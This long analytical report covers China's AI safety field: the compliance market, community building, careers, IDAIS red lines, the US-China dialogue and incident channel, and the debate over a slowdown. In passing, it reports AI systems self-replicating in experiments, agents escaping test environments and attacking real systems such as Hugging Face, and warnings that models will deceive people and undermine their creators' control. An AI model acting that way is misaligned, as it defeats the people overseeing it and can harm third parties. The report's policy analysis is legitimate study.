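Compliance work is the most reliable source of paying customers in Chinese AI safety. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* counts more than 6,000 filings with the CAC and describes the work behind one, which includes a safety report of over 100 pages and a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords. The requirements are the same for Alibaba and for a start-up run by five students.

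ChinaTalk's reporter posed as such a start-up and contacted vendors on the shopping site Taobao, who quoted 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) to handle a filing for a generative AI service. One promised to write the documents in 15 working days and to refund the fee if the CAC rejected them. Some local governments reward companies that register, so a customer may get back more than it paid.

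Besides handling paperwork, RealAI attacks customers' models to find weaknesses, filters their output and monitors them after launch. The AI company SenseTime has signed a cooperation agreement with it. RealAI also publishes safety research, and its services extend to interpretability and loss of control. It would not tell ChinaTalk how many customers it has. Its competitor BotSmart combines registration work with tests of "ideological alignment" and uses its own model to judge the output of other models. BotSmart also earns money outside safety by selling an electronic pen that translates text.

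BotSmart estimates that the Chinese AI safety market was worth 89 billion yuan in 2024 and predicts that it will grow by 22.3 percent a year to 242 billion in 2028. ChinaTalk is sceptical, and the figures are inconsistent. At that rate, the market would reach about 199 billion yuan by 2028, and reaching 242 billion would take growth of about 28 percent a year. The 2024 figure also looks far too high for services of this kind. If all 6,000 filings had cost 80,000 yuan each, the total would be 480 million yuan, about half of 1 percent of 89 billion. Testing and monitoring cost extra, but the estimate probably includes a lot of ordinary cybersecurity.

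Customers for AI safety work mostly buy what regulators require. Chinese law does not require tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, according to NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*. ChinaTalk reports that regulators have hardly reacted when leading Chinese models did badly on such tests, and that they rarely emphasise misalignment. Some companies test voluntarily, including Z.ai, which has used the internet company NetEase to assess dangerous capabilities before release, and Tencent, which tested Hy4 for biological risks. But these companies are too few to give a vendor steady business. Work with no product to certify, such as research on supervising systems cleverer than people, has no obvious customer.

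AI agents could change this. ChinaTalk expects that if regulators made companies liable for what their agents do, companies would need testers who can attack an agent, because a list of banned words would be useless. The mandatory standard now in preparation might also create demand for such testers.

### Student groups and reading lists

Many Western AI safety researchers first learned about the field through effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to work out how to do the most good. Its student groups run reading courses, and some participants go on to safety jobs. People have tried to do the same in China.

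The best first-hand account is Arghya's *Retrospective case study of community building landscape*. In September 2022 Arghya founded a group at NYU Shanghai, a joint Chinese-American university. The group ran an eight-week course, the Arete Fellowship, with weekly readings and discussions, and kept the movement's vocabulary out of its advertising. In the last term, 9 of the 12 participants attended fully. About four made a full or trial pledge to give part of their income to charity, about three became vegetarian, and one was strongly considering a career in AI safety.

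The university committee in charge of student clubs was friendly but never approved the group. It worried about foreign influence because the group had close links to the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford. University staff pressed the group to meet off campus, work with professors or merge with an existing club. Organisers also kept leaving to study at NYU's other campuses. After two terms Arghya paused the group indefinitely, and advised participants who wanted to carry on to reconsider, fearing that people might misinterpret what they said. Running the group at an ordinary Chinese university would probably have been even harder.

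*My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, posted in April 2023, described the Chinese online forums on effective altruism and AI safety as made up mostly of expatriates and people outside China, who wrote largely in English and repeated Western ideas. The writer begged everyone not to pursue one proposal, which was to translate a Harry Potter fan novel by the American AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The writer knew of only one group in China doing technical alignment work. Its founder funded it personally and could not navigate the Western grant system.

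That last claim is probably too bleak, since Concordia AI, using a broader definition, listed 13 key research groups in October of the same year. Another reader, replying to *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, knew many young Chinese people who wanted to do good for the world, though the reader had not lived in China since 2015.

Teaching material was also scarce. Someone asked in *Does China have AI alignment resources/institutions?* whether there was a Mandarin version of AGI Safety Fundamentals, a popular introductory course, and suggested translating it. A six-week discussion group on AI and China in 2023 produced a long reading list, *China x AI Reference List*, but it is in English and probably more useful to foreigners trying to understand China than to Chinese students learning about alignment.

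The need for discretion also makes it harder to raise small sums. A group seeking public donations through Manifund's *AI safety bridge in China seed funding* claims the support of reputable international organisations but prefers not to name them. This may protect people in China, but small donors can't check the claim.

Foreign backing, English jargon and a steady loss of organisers put effective altruism at a disadvantage in China. Labenz heard that some people in China consider AI safety a Western ploy to slow the country down, though he met nobody who believed it.

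Tsinghua's new Qingzhi hub may succeed where the student groups failed. Speakers at its launch named Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London as models. Both centres bring together AI safety researchers, many from small independent organisations. Tsinghua can provide the building, the visitors and official approval, but China has few such organisations to work there.

### A graduate who wants to work on AI risk

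In the United States, a computer science graduate worried about AI can join a small nonprofit and spend years on an idea that neither the government nor any leading company considers important, but a graduate in Beijing usually needs a doctorate first. Concordia AI's 2026 report lists 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities, so students have more supervisors to choose from than they used to. But Corvino calls the PhD route underfunded, and it suits only people who want to do research.

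Starting a career in AI safety can also be difficult. In *AI Safety in China: Part 2*, a forum post unrelated to Concordia AI's newsletter, the writer wanted to start immediately and expected to be more useful in China than in America. The writer had one term of graduate study, and a university had just rejected their application for a full degree. They planned to take online courses for a year and then ask for funding. By the writer's count, fewer than ten people in China worked on technical alignment at the time.

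After a doctorate, graduates can compete for a university post or apply to a state laboratory. The standards committees influence policy but have few positions. Company jobs are becoming more common, and ByteDance's ten new posts are a large addition by Chinese standards. Labenz had the impression that big established companies took safety more seriously than start-ups, perhaps because they had more to lose. Graduates who would rather work on policy or explain the subject to the public have few places to apply beyond Concordia AI and a few university institutes.

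Corvino reports that graduates who care about AI risk are still expected to get a "real" job, and that AI safety is "more of a hobby" in China. In San Francisco, Washington or London it can be a very well-paid career. Even ByteDance is filling some of its safety posts in San Jose, California, according to The News International. 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance* suggests research, policy advice within AI companies, think tanks and translation as careers for people with knowledge of China, and much of this work can be done from abroad. The field in China may therefore lose people who could have started new organisations there, though no published count shows how many Chinese safety researchers leave.

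### Money or belief

Corvino argues that the main bottleneck is material rather than ideological. He met many ambitious people in Beijing who would have loved to work on AI safety full-time. The opposing view is that money is scarce because few people with money or power are worried. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, writes that existential risk is not central to Chinese AI policy or tech culture, partly because Chinese companies think runaway self-improvement is a long way off. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) reports that doomsday warnings feel remote and Western to many people in China.

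AI safety was a fringe subject in America too when its first donors took it up, so low public concern can't be the whole explanation. Labenz observes that an American group needed to convince only one wealthy patron. A Chinese group would also need a legal form that allowed it to accept the money.

The rules still allow rich Chinese donors to fund safety research through public universities. A technology billionaire could give a university 100 million yuan for this work, and officials would probably welcome it as a gift to science. But no large gift of this kind appears to be public. Either these donors are not very worried about AI risks, or they are wary of a subject so close to state security.

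The recent behaviour of companies also supports the view that belief comes first. ByteDance and Tencent expanded their safety work because the dangers became more obvious, not because of the charity rules. The state could also pay for far more research if it gave the subject higher priority. Kendra Schaefer argues in Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. If she is right, officials will pay for tests and defences more readily than for research that might justify slowing down.

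Corvino's argument about independent groups is stronger. Western donors already believe in the cause and will soon have much more to give, so they would probably fund Chinese nonprofits quickly if the law let them. He thinks the Chinese government would refuse large-scale foreign funding even if it were fully convinced that AI risks need addressing. Greater official concern would therefore bring more money to universities, state laboratories and companies, but a small group with an unpopular idea would still need a Chinese donor willing to take a chance on it.

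## How Chinese and Western researchers work together

Chinese and Western safety researchers meet, sign statements, write some papers together and use each other's published tools, but they rarely share money, staff or computers. The Chinese and American governments held their own talks on AI in 2024, let them lapse, and started again in 2026. Some of the researchers' proposals have since appeared in the official talks, but the more demanding ones have not.

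### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The best-known meetings are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao convened them with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. The Safe AI Forum, a Western nonprofit, organises them. Senior scientists talk in private for several days with a few policy experts and people from companies, and then the group publishes a short statement.

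| Meeting | What the participants asked for |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Governments should register models above a certain level of capability. Developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budget on safety. |
| Beijing, March 2024 | No AI system should cross any of five red lines. |
| Venice, September 2024 | Countries should agree on how to prepare for AI emergencies, require safety assurances from developers, and fund independent research on safety and verification. |
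| Shanghai, July 2025 | Developers should give assurances of safety, countries should commit to red lines that others can verify, and funders should invest in systems that are safe by design. |

Under the Beijing red lines, no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction;
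- carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial loss or similar harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other four lines.

These lines are hard to apply, even though they are easy to support. Nine months later, two open-weight models copied themselves in Fudan's experiments. The researchers had told them to do it and supplied what they needed, so a developer could argue that the models had human approval and help. Nobody had the job of deciding whether the models had crossed the line, and both stayed available for download.

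The Shanghai participants tried to deal with this by asking for red lines on a system's behaviour that others can verify. *AI Safety in China* points out that earlier IDAIS statements put most of the risk in the future, whereas the Shanghai signatories wrote that some current systems already showed the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control.

The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and scientists from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Most of them had warned about extreme risks before, so their signatures are weak evidence that concern was spreading. The signature of Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese start-up StepFun, is more informative because founders of Chinese AI companies have seldom signed such documents.

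The scientists can also reach senior officials. Around the time of the Shanghai meeting, Hinton, Yao and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, met Chen Jining, the city's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo. No official is known to have endorsed the IDAIS red lines as a result. The red lines have had their clearest effect on other researchers, who have since written frameworks and tests for the same dangers.

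### Reports, papers and shared tools

Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the 2023 British summit. The report reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and which safeguards work. It makes no policy recommendations, so governments that disagree about policy can take part more easily. For the first full edition, in January 2025, China nominated Zeng Yi to the advisory panel, and Yao and Zhang were senior advisers. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI contributed to that edition and the 2026 edition.

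This gives officials in both countries a common account of the evidence. However, the Chinese contributors are a small part of a large international team, and reviewing published work does not require anyone to share new results.

Researchers in China and the West have also written papers together. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress*, a position paper by Yao, Zhang, Xue, Bengio, Hinton and others, was published in *Science* in May 2024. It argued that companies and governments should greatly increase spending on safety, and repeated some of the proposals from Ditchley Park. There are also joint technical papers, such as the one by researchers in Hong Kong, in Harbin and at Microsoft on how models refuse requests.

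Chinese and Western researchers write fewer papers together than the size of the two research communities would suggest. WIRED found that about 3 percent of the papers at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, had authors at both American and Chinese institutions in 2024 (134 of 4,497) and 2025 (141 of 5,290). These counts cover all AI research, not just AI safety. They also go by employer, so a paper by a Chinese researcher at Stanford and an American colleague counts as purely American.

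According to Stanford University's AI Index, the number of American–Chinese AI papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, but grew by only 2.1 percent in 2021. In a 2024 study of about five million AI papers, AlShebli and colleagues found that joint work by the two countries had more influence than work either did without the other. This may be because good researchers are more likely to find foreign partners, although the study tried to allow for this by comparing similar scientists.

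Chinese and Western researchers share tools much more freely than they write papers together. The Shanghai AI Laboratory used software from Britain's AI Security Institute for part of its 2025 assessment. Concordia AI's monitoring platform relies on published benchmarks, many of them Western, and American researchers run experiments on the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek. The argument over self-replication also took place largely in public, so Fudan and the British institute could improve the evidence without a joint project, a visa or an agreement between governments.

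### Track 2 talks

Chinese and Western experts discuss some subjects that are too sensitive for open papers in Track 2 dialogues, where they do not speak for their governments. Some of these experts used to work in government, and many still advise officials. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution in Washington have held such talks on AI and national security since October 2019. Fu Ying led the Chinese side, and John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings, led the American side.

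Over years of meetings, they discussed military questions that the IDAIS scientists mostly don't address, such as whether some targets should be off limits to AI-enabled weapons and how to keep AI from causing accidents around nuclear forces. They also worked on a glossary, which is useful because two delegations could otherwise agree to promote AI anquan and only later discover that one meant preventing accidents and the other meant preventing hostile attacks.

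In July 2025 two institutes at Tsinghua held a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. Their partners were Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment and two groups at Oxford. According to *AI Safety in China*, people from industry, universities, think tanks and international organisations took part under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

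That rule lets a participant test an idea without committing a government to it, but it also makes the results almost impossible to check. An organiser can claim that a dialogue prepared the way for an official agreement, and outsiders can't see whether officials had read its papers or reached the same idea by themselves. Publicly criticising the government's position would also be much riskier for a Chinese participant from a state university than for a former American official, who can criticise the White House the next day.

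### Contact with companies

Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts privately in Geneva in July and October 2023, the Financial Times reported in January 2024. Companies know more than academics about their newest models, so a frank exchange with them could be more useful, but they also risk revealing more secrets.

Concordia AI visited OpenAI in October 2026 and briefed technical staff and other employees on China's approach to AI safety. Maxwell, citing Politico, adds that the delegation met technology companies in New York and Washington, attended an invitation-only conference in Berkeley, and took part in events around the United Nations General Assembly. Google DeepMind has joined discussions that Concordia AI hosted. Anthropic did not answer Politico's questions.

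The American researchers mainly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing advanced AI if the United States did the same, and how seriously Chinese companies and researchers took the risks. Brian Tse and Ng could describe the debate in China, but they could not make promises for Beijing or Alibaba. The visit produced no public agreement or joint test. It was probably useful because it corrected wrong ideas that American engineers had about China, which matters if they think they must race because nobody there worries about safety.

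### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to them the previous November. Officials from the White House and the State Department met a delegation led by China's foreign ministry. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology. The two sides issued no joint statement, and no second round followed.

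In their one clear agreement, reached in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement set no rules for other weapons and included no way to check that either side kept to it.

At the Beijing summit of May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports an argument by former American officials that such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That argument may persuade sceptics in Congress, but a cautious Chinese official would fear giving Washington that insight, so the talks need to cover subjects on which both sides learn something.

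The first session took place in September 2026 during the eighth round of trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired it, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Diplomats and security officials had led the delegations in Geneva. Trade officials meet often and have their presidents' attention, which the Geneva talks lacked. But a quarrel over tariffs could now interrupt the AI discussion, and neither chair is an expert on models that escape their test environments.

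After the Washington summit later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. They are nearly identical, but the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese State Council writes "AI". The "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as the Americans call it, therefore covers AI in general, not just machines far cleverer than people. The White House promised the next exchange "by" November, and the State Council promised it "in" November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) also uses "by".

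The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which took its account from Xinhua.

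Bessent later told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go well beyond nuclear weapons. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this commitment.

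It is also vague. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. An officer with ten seconds to approve a target is technically involved in the decision but might not have time to question the recommendation. Liao also said that experts still lacked concrete scenarios for how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Track 2 groups could write those scenarios without waiting for their governments.

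UDN reported that the two sides had set the next dialogue for 27 November and had discussed its agenda and participants online and in person. It is not clear whether the meeting went ahead. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where officials will have another chance to announce results.

### What the incident channel would need

The US-China AI incident channel is the most practical result so far, but governments can announce a channel long before it works. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo said it would likely be used if an AI agent gained unauthorised access to computers in either country. He said each government first needs a system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents to it. The two governments must then agree on how serious an incident has to be before one tells the other, and technical staff,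 perhaps from existing safety institutes, have to run the channel.

China already requires companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents, but a model that hides its abilities from testers may not count as one. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the US and Chinese governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and says both leaders should quickly learn of any incident involving nuclear command.

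If an AI agent from an American company broke into a Chinese hospital's network, Chinese officials would see only an attack from American computers in the first hour. A quick message explaining that the agent had escaped, with technical details to help the hospital block it, could prevent retaliation. But the sender would have to admit fault and reveal something about the agent, and an attacker could send a false message to disguise a deliberate attack. Triolo thinks that whether the channel for such messages survives will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

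Officials also have to answer when the other side calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before a crisis. They work at the Institute for Security and Technology, which has some stake in the subject because it is developing a crisis communication system, but the balloon episode supports their argument. Using a channel routinely, even for small incidents or monthly tests, would give officials a reason to trust it.

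### Where the experts' ideas went

| Experts' proposal | What the governments had done by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Keep humans in control of nuclear weapons | Agreed in Lima in 2024 |
| Prepare together for AI emergencies | Agreed on an incident channel, without publishing details |
| Exchange methods for testing models | Bessent said he expected this |
| Commit to red lines that others can verify | Nothing public |
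| Spend a third of AI research budgets on safety | Nothing public |
| Require safety measures before release | No joint commitment |

The governments took up the least burdensome ideas, such as an incident channel, which doesn't slow any company down or open a laboratory to foreign inspectors. Red lines with verification would do both, at least for a developer whose model came close to a red line.

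The researchers don't deserve all the credit for the first three rows. The comparison with Cold War hotlines is obvious, and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 had given both governments a good reason to want a warning system. But the Venice participants had asked for emergency agreements two years before the governments announced a channel, so officials already had a proposal to build on.

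Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article published in Caixin on 24 November, proposes that the dialogue turn next to what developers must do before they release a system. Exchanging advice on testing, as Bessent described it, would be a first step. Agreeing on a shared minimum would be much harder, because China's compulsory review before release deals mainly with content and the American government prefers voluntary testing. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, has said that the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes any limit on the competition hard to negotiate.

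### Why cooperation stays small

Travel is the first practical obstacle. In 2020 Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that the United States linked to China's military. In May 2025 his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, promised to revoke Chinese students' visas "aggressively", though Trump later said he would welcome 600,000 of them. Early in 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and founders to avoid the United States, partly for fear they would reveal secrets. A student planning a doctorate can't rely on either government's policy staying the same. Concordia AI's tour shows well-connected people can still travel, but the field also needs its junior researchers to meet.

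American export controls affect collaboration less directly. They largely exempt published research, so an American may read a BAAI paper and can often discuss or co-write work meant for publication. BAAI is now on the Entity List, so sending it unpublished code or technical data may require a licence. A university's lawyers may forbid the whole project rather than examine each file. BAAI hosted the 2024 dialogue that produced the red lines, so the listing affects one of the few Chinese institutions with experience of such meetings.

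US limits on access to computing power could also make joint experiments harder, because partners often need to run the same large model. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing time. The rule is meant to slow Chinese AI, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to it.

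Political suspicion has grown even as the presidents meet. According to AsiaOne, Bessent calls Chinese models "dangerous" and says the American lead is the best defence against them. Maxwell reports that the administration is considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, and that two Republican lawmakers are investigating such use. An American laboratory that works with Chinese researchers therefore risks congressional scrutiny. In China, researchers face the suspicion that foreigners promote safety to hold the country back.

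The most serious objection to joint safety research is that it can also improve capability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began partly as alignment research, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell. A method that makes an agent follow instructions more reliably would help an army as well as a hospital. Sharing tests carries a similar risk, because a detailed set of hacking tasks can be used to train a model to hack. China shares this concern, and its proposed ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware could make it harder to send attack tests to a foreign partner, depending on how officials apply it.

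### What they think they can share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers whether cooperation in each area might advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by putting a back door into shared software. It argues that verification and shared protocols are the most suitable areas for cooperation.

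Verification means checking that a country or company is keeping an agreement, such as a limit on the size of a training run. Rivals have a special reason to develop verification methods together, because neither will trust a method that only the other has examined. Joint work carries some risk, since a partner who helps design a method also learns where it might fail, but a weakness both sides know about is better than one that only the other side has found.

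Protocols are agreed procedures for tasks such as reporting an incident or managing risk during development. They contain few technical secrets. The first *Singapore Consensus*, from 2025, compares this kind of cooperation to rival aircraft makers sharing safety information, since a crash hurts confidence in the whole industry. The comparison is fair for accidents but works less well for cyberweapons, which a government might want because they are dangerous to others.

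Joint evaluations are harder to classify. Two laboratories can safely compare how they detect a model that recognises a test, or how many attempts they allow. They have good reason to withhold questions about making a pathogen and the results of attacks on unpatched systems. A workable compromise is to share the method and the score while each laboratory writes its own dangerous questions.

Alignment and interpretability fall somewhere in between. Researchers in both countries already publish a great deal on both, so discussing finished papers gives away little. Sharing a leading company's unpublished methods would give away more, particularly if they make its models more useful. At the 2025 Shanghai conference, Harry Shum, a former Microsoft executive, recommended cooperation on basic research and regular talks on specific subjects to build trust. Schmidt, who shared the stage with him,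 proposed red lines and staff exchanges.

A common scale for the severity of incidents would be a sensible place to begin. TC260 already has voluntary guidelines for grading incidents, and American companies have published detailed accounts of agents that escaped. Researchers could use these public documents to apply the Chinese grades to the American cases and see where they disagree. The two governments will need a scale like this before they can decide which incidents are serious enough to report to each other.

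## How Chinese experts and officials argue about frontier risk

China and the United States would disagree about how likely the worst AI incidents are, and whether preventing them justifies slowing development, even if they shared a scale for incidents. Chinese scientists, officials and companies also disagree about these questions among themselves, though less publicly than Americans do.

### Scientists who warn of loss of control

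According to MIRI, Turing Award winner Andrew Yao warned in June 2025 that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people". Zeng Yi told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction, and he signed that year's open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. In April 2026 he said that nobody had a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe.

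Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, is less well known abroad but may have had a more important audience, because he briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. Three months later he told the Shanghai conference that an AI in charge of its own training would develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He added that rushing AI into use might give a country or company a temporary advantage but would probably weaken human oversight. *AI Safety in China* notes that only one slide of his talk dealt with safety. There is no public record of whether he gave the Politburo the same warning.

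This concern predates ChatGPT. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* traces BAAI chairman Huang Tiejun's interest in advanced AI and its safety to an article he wrote in 2015.

### Officials who expect to govern it

Chinese officials have generally treated AI as powerful but governable, according to Reuters' report in The Standard (2026). They expect standards, regulation and state supervision to contain the risks. But their warnings have become more specific and now come from more senior people. The table draws on that report, MIRI's collection of statements, and The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'* (2026).

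| Date | Source | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Zhang Jun, ambassador to the UN | AI could become a "runaway wild horse", so people need a stop button |
| September 2024 | TC260's framework, version 1.0 | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power |
| January 2025 | Ding Xuexiang, vice premier | Reckless competition between countries will produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everyone ignores |
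| September 2025 | TC260's framework, version 2.0 | A sudden "leap" in intelligence could come before all this |
| June 2026 | Li Qiang, premier | Slow regulation could have serious consequences as the risk of "losing control of technology" grows |
| July 2026 | Xi Jinping, president | Countries must keep improving their measures against loss of control |
| September 2026 | Wang Lihong, senior CAC official | Frontier models could escape test environments and attack real systems |

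Wang's warning is the easiest to act on because it describes something that had already happened. According to Chan, a senior CAC official spoke of "extreme loss of control" and cited the American incidents. Xi's wording is harder to interpret. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that "control" in the speech covers more than an AI system going rogue.

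Officials have been willing to delay products. In 2023, Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI. But the delay affected only public release, and companies could keep training new models while they waited. A slowdown in frontier development would have to limit training too.

### The call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that the leading laboratories must improve their models more slowly. He predicted that otherwise a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly supported him.

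Amodei wrote that a worldwide AI slowdown would need China's cooperation. He also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger", and asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), Amodei also wanted a crackdown on chip smuggling and on China's remote use of data centres abroad.

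China's foreign ministry rejected Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call to curb the country's AI development without denying that AI is dangerous. Two days after the call, ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He was milder the next day, saying that the speed of AI development made it more important to strengthen safeguards and prevent AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

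State media questioned his motives. In Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, argues that the leading companies want to turn a temporary technical lead into permanent barriers. Liu Dian of Fudan University says established companies can afford audits and safety tests more easily than newcomers. The newspaper also notes that the essay appeared a day after the press disclosed Anthropic's plans for a share sale that could raise $100 billion.

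One reply is that a company about to sell shares has little reason to tell investors that its industry should grow more slowly. Zhang answers that Anthropic could then present weaker revenue growth as responsible leadership. Neither side can prove what Amodei was thinking. His motives don't settle whether his prediction is right, and a rule can be necessary even if a company profits from it.

The companies' actions are better evidence of whether they are sincere. Global Times cited reports that Anthropic had not slowed its own work. By the end of November, however, Amodei and Altman said that their companies had slowed internal development, and Altman said the slowdown had done real competitive harm (Kanchwala, 2026, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*). These are the companies' own statements, but they weaken the charge of hypocrisy.

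The complaint about containment is harder to answer. Amodei asked China to join a slowdown while the United States kept restricting its access to chips. An American might see the restrictions as insurance in case China cheats. To a Chinese official, China is being asked to both slow down and accept the restrictions, with nothing offered in return. Events since then have probably reinforced this view. President Trump rejected the slowdown, calling such efforts part of a "SICK conspiracy", but in November his administration restricted remote access to advanced chips, much as Amodei had asked.

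Even the hostile articles left room for cooperation. China Daily called the American companies' alliance a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that the newspaper also said China and the United States should cooperate on risks that neither could manage alone.

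### What a slowdown would cost Beijing

Suppose a Chinese company is seven months behind the Americans and both sides improve at the same speed. The company will reach today's American level in seven months. If both sides slow to half speed, it will need fourteen. If only the Americans slow to half speed, the Chinese company will catch up with them in fourteen months, provided it can keep up its own pace with fewer new American models to learn from. Beijing would therefore benefit most if the Americans alone slowed down, which is the outcome Washington most wants to avoid.

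A chip shortage is also slowing Chinese developers. At a Beijing summit in January 2026, Yao Shunyu, a leading AI researcher at Tencent, said the main bottlenecks were chip production and software. He singled out lithography, the step that prints circuits onto silicon (ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026)). A voluntary limit on top of the shortage would make it harder for them to catch up.

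A delay might still be worthwhile if it prevented an imminent disaster. Amodei's case relies heavily on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems and development accelerates beyond human control. American laboratory leaders think this may begin soon. Chan reports that Chinese companies are working on it too but expect the takeoff much later, partly because they have less computing power, and that policymakers seem to agree. For both groups, slowing down would mean an immediate sacrifice for a distant benefit.

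This reasoning has two problems. A runaway American system could harm China even if Chinese companies were not close to building one. Chen Yixin, the state security minister, already regards American models as a serious threat to China's critical infrastructure. The expected dates may also be changing. Experts at a forum in Hong Kong in early December agreed that the industry was already dealing with recursive self-improvement. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who moderated the discussion, said that it had begun and was no longer just a theory, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*.

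The speakers still opposed a general slowdown. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. This is more precise than slowing everything down, but someone would have to identify such systems in time. Xue warned at the same forum that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross its limits.

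Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation. He wants companies to report incidents, and evidence and market forces to set the pace of development. But aviation regulators ground aircraft when they cannot explain a fault. China's regulator was the first to ground the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes. Gong's comparison therefore supports stopping a particular AI model after a serious incident, even if it doesn't support slowing the whole industry.

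Beijing might prefer a different kind of limit, an equal ceiling on the size of training runs. The Americans have more computing power, so they would probably reach the ceiling first, and China could then catch up. For the same reason, Washington would be unlikely to agree.

### Whether to keep publishing the weights

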